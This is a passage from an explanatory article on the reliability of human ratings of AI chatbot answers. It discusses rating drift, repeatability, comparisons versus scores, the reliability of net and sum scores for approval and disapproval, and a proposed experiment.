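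Any absolute rating, including a disapproval rating, could drift in the same way. If the average disapproval of a chatbot's answers rises from 3 to 4 over a year, the chatbot may have become worse or its users may have become harder to please. A company could find out which by mixing the same old answers into each month's work and checking whether disapproval of those answers also rises. Repeating the same prompts and answers would be a stricter test than using unchanged models, which still receive new prompts. Chen and colleagues also suggest asking for both a forced choice and a judgement of acceptability on every comparison, so that a company can track each separately.

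The Arena votes cannot show whether approval or disapproval changed. A voter may reject an answer because it no longer impresses her or because its faults annoy her more. An answer like B, correct but thin, might have pleased people in 2023 and bored them a year later without anyone disliking it more. Rating approval and disapproval separately on a fixed set of answers would distinguish these changes. A company would want to know which had happened, because lower approval calls for more ambitious answers and higher disapproval calls for fewer mistakes.

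This kind of drift matters little when people repeat a rating after a few days. At 1.9 points a month, the chance that a voter rejects both answers would rise by only about 0.2 points in three days. The drift matters much more to a developer who combines ratings from different years or uses a fixed cut-off, such as discarding any answer with disapproval above 5.

### Choices after three days

Individuals can change their choices while the average stays steady, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small direct test of whether individuals repeat their choices. Participants read two answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. They chose on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. Three days later,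 ten people returned and judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First choice | Favored the same answer three days later |
|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Someone choosing at random from the five options would favor the original answer again 40% of the time, so these choices contain real information. But raters did not repeat about a third of them three days later. Slight preferences seem less stable, as expected, although with so few people the difference between 74% and 59% could easily be chance. Some of the changes may also have been small, since moving from "slightly better" to "about the same" counts as a failure to repeat.

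Because slight preferences were so unreliable, the researchers left them out when training and testing their reward model, which reduced the data to 291 pairs. This is sensible for learning clear preferences. But a slight preference can mean that both answers are similar or that each has a serious advantage and a serious fault, so the exclusion also removes the close calls for which separate approval and disapproval ratings would be most useful. The repeated pairs also included none that a participant had first judged "about the same", so the test cannot show whether people are consistently torn or consistently indifferent.

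### Comparing items and scoring them one at a time

The Arena votes suggest that comparisons are more stable than absolute judgements over many months. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, found that people also agreed with each other more when making comparisons than when giving absolute scores. They asked 15 experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts for each of three types of painting. The experts scored each painting from 1 to 5 for qualities such as composition and brush technique, and compared the same paintings in pairs.

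The researchers turned each expert's judgements into a ranking and measured how well the rankings agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. Agreement was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. It was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of painting type and quality, and the difference tended to be larger for subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

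This advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues used equal numbers of judgements, so the larger number of comparisons does not fully explain it. Each expert had scored a painting once for each quality but compared it with about 24 others. A five-point scale also puts many paintings on the same step, which limits how precisely it can rank them. The study supports the Arena finding only indirectly, because it measured agreement between experts, not consistency over time.

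Comparisons still could not show how good the paintings were, so Zhao and colleagues used paintings whose scores the experts agreed on as fixed points and placed the others around them. Two methods of converting comparisons into scores then gave nearly identical results. Without the fixed points, the average gap between their scores grew from 0.16 to 0.28 points on the five-point scale.

Approval and disapproval ratings are scores for single items, so they probably share the weaknesses of such scores. To avoid these, a company could ask raters to compare two answers, choosing which has more that they like and which has more that they dislike. For the car-rental answers, the rater would choose Answer A both times, which a single preference question would not show. This would separate a mixed answer from a dull one without requiring her to remember what a 6 means. But the company would still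 need some absolute ratings for reference, because comparisons alone can't separate two mixed answers from two dull ones.

### Tasks with high consistency

Some judgements of AI outputs are much more stable. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale. After a substantial delay, the annotators judged some of the pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They made 24 repeat judgements for each of three questions.

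| Question | Same score again | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |

No repeat rating differed from the original by more than one point. One point is a quarter of the range of a five-point scale, so the contrast with the PRISM results is weaker than it looks. The change from 63 to 85 that Ghafouri and colleagues counted as inconsistent would be at most one point here. The task is also different, because a person can judge whether two texts make the same points without deciding whether they like either.

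The same study shows why disagreement between people is poor evidence that each person's judgements are unstable. Different annotators agreed only modestly about meaning, scoring 0.33 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Yet each annotator's own judgements of meaning were the most repeatable of the three. People seem to have had different but fairly settled ideas of what counts as the same meaning. Raters could likewise disagree about how annoying a permit error is while each remains consistent.

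Agreement can also be very high when quality varies in obvious ways. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people score 300 answers from GPT-2, a tiny model by current standards, on a scale from 0 to 100. The questions covered facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.967. Nobody scored the answers twice, but people whose scores were mostly noise could not have agreed so closely. GPT-2 makes plain mistakes, and raters who can check an answer against the question have little reason to change their minds about it.

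Two AI judges in the same study were highly repeatable but agreed poorly with people. One gave the same score three times in a row for 97.3% of the answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the human average. Repeatability is therefore not enough to make a rating useful. For example, a person who gave every answer a 5 for both approval and disapproval would be perfectly consistent, but the ratings would be worthless.

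### Measuring stability during ordinary work

Since stability varies so much with the task, a company would need to test its own raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and preferably in a different session. They estimate that it takes 15 to 20 repeats to judge one person's consistency. For a project with 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each, repeating 5% of them would add $250 to the $5,000 cost.

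They also recommend an "unsure" option, so that people without an opinion don't have to invent one. The evidence on whether this makes the remaining answers more stable is mixed. Alwin and Krosnick cite an earlier study in which it did. But they also analysed 96 questions from five American surveys that interviewed the same people three times, and found that questions offering "don't know" were no more reliable than the others. Questions tended to be more reliable when they had more response options and when more of those options were labelled in words. The questions also differed in topic, so the format may not have been the cause.

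Which answers are repeated could matter as much as how many. Repeating mostly greetings might make raters look more erratic than they are, and repeating mostly obvious failures would make them look steadier. A company that wants to identify mixed reactions should include plenty of answers like A, with real strengths and faults, and ask for both approval and disapproval ratings each time.

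## How reliable two ratings must be to add information

If a company has its raters repeat some of their judgements, it can calculate whether a separate disapproval rating is worth collecting. The result depends on how consistent the raters are and how strongly approval and disapproval move in opposite directions. The same two ratings can give a reliable net score (approval minus disapproval) but a sum that is mostly noise.

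Alwin and Krosnick define reliability as the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from real differences instead of random error. Suppose a rater scores her approval of many AI answers. If 70% of the variation in her scores reflects how much she likes each answer and 30% comes from slips and passing moods, the reliability is 0.7. If her opinions don't change, her scores should also have a correlation of 0.7 with a second set she gives on another day.

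Reliability is a property of a set of scores, not of the scale used to produce them. A careful rater's scores will have low reliability on a batch of nearly identical answers, because there is little real variation to measure.

### Why the sum score is more fragile

Suppose approval and disapproval ratings each have a variance of 1 and a reliability of ρ, so ρ of each variance comes from real reactions and 1 − ρ comes from error. Let *r* be the correlation between the two ratings. If the errors are independent of each other, *r* comes entirely from the real reactions.

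The variance of a difference is the two variances added together minus twice the covariance, which gives 2 − 2*r* for the net score. The real part of that is 2ρ − 2*r*. Dividing the real part by the total gives the net score's reliability, and changing the sign of *r* gives the sum score's:

reliability of net score = (ρ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

reliability of sum score = (ρ + *r*) / (1 + *r*)

Revelle and Condon (2014), in *Reliability*, give more general versions for two measures with different reliabilities.

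If ρ is 0.7 and *r* is −0.5, the net score has a reliability of 0.80 and the sum score only 0.40. Both have an error variance of 0.6, but because the two ratings are negatively correlated, subtracting one from the other gives a real variance of 2.4, while adding them gives only 0.4. If ρ is 0.5 and *r* is unchanged, the net score's reliability is 0.67 and the sum score's is 0, so a company could have a usable overall score but no information about ambivalence.

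Psychologists usually worry about the opposite case, because the tests they subtract from one another are often positively correlated. In Revelle and Condon's example, a verbal test and a spatial test each have a reliability of 0.9 and correlate at 0.8 with each other. Their sum has a reliability of 0.94, but their difference has a reliability of only 0.5. Cattell (1982), in *The Clinical Use of Difference Scores*, notes that differences are most reliable when the correlation is negative, as it usually is for approval and disapproval.

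Sloppier raters explain only part of the drop from 0.40 to 0 in the illustration. Williams and Zimmerman point out in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* that the observed correlation also depends on reliability, since error weakens it. With equal reliabilities, *r* is ρ times the true correlation. When ρ is 0.5 and *r* is −0.5, the true correlation must be −1, so approval and disapproval are exact opposites and the sum score has nothing to measure. In the case where ρ is 0.7, the true correlation is about −0.71. If the same raters became careless and ρ fell to 0.5, *r* would weaken to −0.36 and the sum score's reliability would be 0.22, which is poor but not zero.

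It therefore makes more sense to fix the true correlation and ask how reliable the ratings must be. The last column of this table uses 0.7, a common but arbitrary standard, as a target for the sum score.

| True correlation | Net score, if ρ = 0.7 | Sum score, if ρ = 0.7 | ρ needed for a sum score of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.25 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| −0.5 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
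| −0.7 | 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| −0.9 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.96 |

The corrected correlations between pleasant and unpleasant moods were around −0.9. If approval and disapproval of AI answers are as strongly opposed, hardly any rater will be consistent enough for a single pair of ratings to give a useful sum score. Ordinary consistency would be enough if the true correlation is closer to −0.25.

The formulas also assume that the two ratings vary equally, which they may not. Raters who like most answers will use much of the approval scale and little of the disapproval scale. Suppose approval has twice the standard deviation of disapproval, with ρ at 0.7 and *r* at −0.5 as before. The sum score's reliability rises from 0.40 to 0.50, but only because the sum now mostly reflects approval and so correlates with the net score. The part of the sum that the net score can't predict has a reliability of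 0.41, almost unchanged.

Ambivalence measures can be fairly repeatable when people know the subject well. In Riketta and Ziegler, *Self-ambivalence and self-esteem*, measures of mixed feelings about oneself had retest correlations of 0.53 and 0.72 over four weeks. People have had much longer to form an opinion of themselves than of a chatbot's answer, so ambivalence measures for AI outputs will probably be less repeatable. In an earlier experiment, Riketta (2000), 100 German students judged a fictitious person in one of five conditions meant to produce different levels of ambivalence. The conditions accounted for only 12% to 21% of the variation in the ambivalence measures. The rest was a mixture of noise and real differences in how students reacted to the same person.

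### What repetition can and can't fix

Averaging several ratings cancels some of the error. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings when one rating has a reliability of ρ:

*n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A sum score with a reliability of 0.40 reaches 0.57 if the same rater judges the answer twice, 0.67 with three judgements and 0.77 with five. If the reliability is 0, it stays at 0 however often she judges the answer, because she is only averaging noise.

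The formula requires the errors to be independent, and memory can prevent that. If the rater remembers giving Answer A two 8s, she may repeat the numbers, errors included. Revelle and Condon quote a 1937 warning that retests give figures that are too high for this reason. Rereading can also change the task, because someone who spotted the permit error on Monday will look for it on Friday and may barely glance at the advice on traffic zones. Collecting five independent judgements of one answer from one person could easily take weeks, which is too slow for most commercial work.

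Companies more often get several ratings by asking several people, but that measures something else. Revelle and Condon explain that reliability depends on what the ratings are meant to generalise to. In their example, two clinicians rate 12 patients on six symptoms. The ratings have a reliability of 0.77 for predicting how other clinicians would rate the same six symptoms, and 0.66 for predicting ratings of other symptoms too.

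For AI feedback, the question is whether the company wants to know about a person or about an answer. Suppose the variation in sum scores has three parts (the numbers are invented):

- One part comes from answers that nearly everyone finds more mixed than others.
- Three parts come from lasting personal reactions, such as one rater's dislike of long answers.
- Six parts are noise.

A single rating measures one rater's lasting reaction with a reliability of (1 + 3) / 10, or 0.40. Averaging five ratings from that rater reduces the noise to 6/5 and raises the reliability to 0.77, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Averaging one rating from each of five other people reduces the noise too, but it also removes most of the personal reactions. That average would account for only about 9% of the variation in the first rater's lasting reactions. It would measure how people in general react to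 the answer with a reliability of 0.36.

That second measure may be more useful to a company training a model for millions of users, but it can't show which people are torn.

### Noise that looks like ambivalence

Errors do more than blur the ratings. They also make some people with clear opinions look ambivalent.

A rater who loves an answer and dislikes nothing about it has true ratings of 4 for approval and 0 for disapproval, on scales from 0 to 4. Suppose, for illustration, that each rating has a 20% chance of being a slip, meaning a random whole number from 0 to 4. Her approval rating will be 2 or higher 92% of the time, and her disapproval rating will be 2 or higher 12% of the time. A company that counted raters as ambivalent when both ratings were at least 2 would therefore misclassify her in about 11% of her judgements.

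This happens because her disapproval is at the bottom of the scale, where an error can only push it up. An indifferent rater, with true ratings of 0 and 0, would look ambivalent only 1.4% of the time, because both ratings would have to be wrong at once. So false ambivalence appears mostly on answers that people clearly love or hate. You can't detect it from averages, because the enthusiast's sum score still averages 4.

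Repeated ratings can remove most of these false cases. Suppose 10% of raters truly feel 4 and 4 about an answer, and the other 90% feel 4 and 0. With the same rate of slips, fewer than half of the raters who reach the cut-off on one day would have mixed feelings. If the company counted only raters who reached it on two separate days, about 87% of them would have mixed feelings. However, it would miss 28% of all raters with mixed feelings.

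Extreme scores also tend to move back toward the average when the measurement is repeated, which is called regression to the mean. Revelle and Condon describe flight instructors who concluded that praise was harmful because trainees flew worse after an excellent flight. An excellent flight is partly luck, so the next one is usually more ordinary whatever the instructor does. Similarly, if the average sum score is 8 and the reliability is 0.40, an answer with a sum score of 16 would be expected to score only about 11 the next time. A company that revised the answers that looked most mixed and had them rated again would therefore see ambivalence fall even if the revisions achieved nothing.

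### When the two errors are related

The reliability formulas above assume that errors in the approval rating are unrelated to errors in the disapproval rating. *The reliability of difference scores when errors are correlated* shows that this assumption doesn't follow from the basic theory of test scores. The assumption is doubtful when a person gives both ratings within the same minute.

The errors in the two ratings could be positively or negatively correlated. A rater who feels emphatic might choose higher numbers for both approval and disapproval. A rater who skims the answer and misses the permit error will approve too much and disapprove too little. Williams and Zimmerman show that when the errors are positively correlated, the usual formula understates the reliability of a difference. By the same algebra, it overstates the reliability of a sum.

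The table shows how wrong the formula can be. The invented raters have the same real reactions in every row, and each rating has a reliability of 0.7.

| Correlation between the two errors | Sum score's reliability according to the formula | Sum score's actual reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| +0.5 (emphatic mood) | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| −0.5 (missed mistake) | 0.14 | 0.57 |

If raters judge the same answers on two days, a company can avoid the problem by adding up each day's ratings and correlating the two sets of sum scores directly, instead of using the formula. A mood or an oversight that affects both ratings on the first day will then count as error, provided it has passed by the second day.

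A habit of agreeing, or of choosing high numbers, can last for years. In Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert, *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, people answered two unrelated sets of questions a year apart, and their habits had an important stable component. *The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* reports that a lasting trait accounted for about half or slightly more of the variation in people's tendencies to agree and to choose extreme options.

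A stable response habit raises measured reliability just as a stable opinion does. In the earlier example, where each rating was 50% true attitude, 20% response habit and 30% noise, true attitudes made up only about 7% of the variation in the sum score. Yet if the habit stays the same, the score's retest reliability is 0.60. With five repeats, its reliability would be 0.88, but true attitudes would still make up only about 10% of its variation, and the company would mostly be measuring who tends to give high numbers. Alwin and Krosnick call it a grave error to infer from a measure's reliability that it measures the right thing.

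The net score escapes this, because a habit that raises both ratings equally disappears when one is subtracted from the other.

One remedy is to compare each rater's sum scores with her own average over a standard set of answers. This removes any habit that affects all her ratings equally, but it would also remove a real tendency to have mixed feelings about everything. Another remedy is to measure the habit separately. Billiet and Davidov (2008) did this in Belgian election surveys with balanced sets of favourable and unfavourable statements about the same subject. Someone who agrees with both kinds across several subjects is probably agreeing out of habit.

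### A second rating or a repeat?

A company with the budget for one more rating can ask about disapproval now or repeat the original question later. These options are more similar than they seem. If liking and disliking are exact opposites, the disapproval question repeats the approval question with the scale reversed. In that case, *r* equals −ρ and the net score's reliability is 2ρ / (1 + ρ), the Spearman–Brown formula for two ratings. The disapproval question then makes the net score more precise but doesn't measure anything new.

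Suppose a single bipolar rating also has a reliability of 0.7. Asking for it twice on different days would raise the reliability to 0.82. Separate approval and disapproval ratings with a correlation of −0.5 give a net score with a reliability of 0.80, and they also provide a sum score. On these figures, the company loses very little reliability by splitting the question.

The time needed also favours the second scale. If reading an answer takes a minute and each rating takes five seconds, a rater could judge 55 answers in an hour on one scale or 51 on two. If she had to come back and reread every answer, she could cover only 27.

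However, a mistake made in one reading affects both ratings. If a missed error pushes approval up and disapproval down, as in the last row of the table above, the net score's reliability is only 0.73, hardly better than a single rating. Rating the answer again on another day gives the rater another chance to notice the mistake. The most efficient plan is probably to ask for both ratings every time and repeat them for a small share of the answers. If the repeats show that the sum score has almost no reliability, the company can drop the second scale.

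### A study that could settle the question

Even a reliable sum score is worth collecting only if it predicts something a company cares about, and a well-designed experiment could test whether it does.

The outputs should include many answers with both serious strengths and serious faults, along with some that are dull, plainly good or plainly bad. Raters would be users who want the information, not paid annotators. A computer would randomly assign each rater to a one-scale group or a two-scale group. Asking everyone for both kinds of rating would require fewer raters, but answering the separate questions can change a rater's overall verdict.

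The two-scale group would use the strict two-step format, with a yes-or-no question before each scale. Half of its raters would start with dislike, and all of them would get the opposite order when they repeated an item. The one-scale group needs a matching two-step format, because otherwise any advantage for the two-scale group might come from the extra step. Its raters could first say whether the answer was good, bad or neither, and then how good or how bad.

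Everyone would judge the same answers three times, about a week apart. Three sessions make it possible to separate noise from changes of mind. Noise weakens the correlation between any two sessions by the same amount, but if opinions are shifting, the first and third sessions will agree less than the first and second. Each session would also include new answers and a fixed set of reference answers, which would show whether standards are drifting.

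With the timings above, the two-scale group would take 35 minutes to rate 30 answers. The one-scale group could judge 32 in that time, and it should be allowed to use the extra two judgments for repeats so that both methods take the same time.

Three outcomes would serve as tests:

- **Felt conflict:** on a different day from the ratings, people say how torn they feel about each answer.
- **Requested edits:** people change the answer or ask for changes, and researchers who haven't seen the ratings sort these into corrections and additions.
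- **Later use:** people carry out a real task, such as writing a checklist for the trip, and software records which answers they open and copy from.

Edits are probably the best of the three tests, because Answers A and B need different kinds of edits and their identical net scores can't predict which kind each needs. Felt conflict is the weakest, because people who choose high numbers on the rating scales may also do so when rating how conflicted they feel.

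For each outcome, the researchers would first predict the result from the net score alone and then add the sum score:

outcome = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × net + *b*₂ × sum

If *b*₂ is zero, approval and disapproval have equal and opposite effects, and the net score is enough. The sum can matter even when nobody is ambivalent, if one reaction counts for more than the other. Locke and Braun, for example, compared how American and Chinese students answered positive and negative statements about themselves. In all four sets of data, life satisfaction was clearly related to how students answered the positive statements and only weakly, if at all, to how they answered the negative ones. A net score would have given both the same weight.

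Researchers who want to show that ambivalence itself matters also have to add Locke and Braun's terms for which way each person leans. Ullrich, Schermelleh-Engel and Böttcher (2008) similarly argue in *The Moderator Effect That Wasn't There* that an ambivalence index on its own mixes up its effects with those of the two ratings it is calculated from. Locke and Braun also warn that subtracting the group average from each rating, as researchers often do before this kind of analysis, could change who counts as leaning positive.

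Adding a predictor never makes a model fit its own data worse, so the researchers have to compare the equations on raters and answers they didn't use to fit them. They should also compare the two-scale group's predictions with those from the one-scale group's ratings, including its extra repeats, because a net score is not quite the same as a bipolar rating, and beating it wouldn't prove that two scales are better than one.

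The study would have to be fairly large, because noise in the ratings makes real correlations look smaller. As Revelle and Condon explain, a measure's correlation with anything else can't exceed the square root of its reliability, which is 0.63 for a sum score with a reliability of 0.40. If the true sum score had a correlation of 0.30 with later edits, the observed correlation would be about 0.19. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation, 0.30 takes about 85 independent judgements and 0.19 takes about 215. Judgements by the same person aren't independent, so a few hundred raters in each group would be a sensible minimum.

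If the sum score is stable from week to week but predicts none of the three outcomes, it most likely reflects a response habit, which the researchers could check with a balanced set of statements on unrelated subjects. If the sum score predicts edits but not felt conflict, the second scale would still be worth having, because developers need to know what to fix more than how the rater felt.
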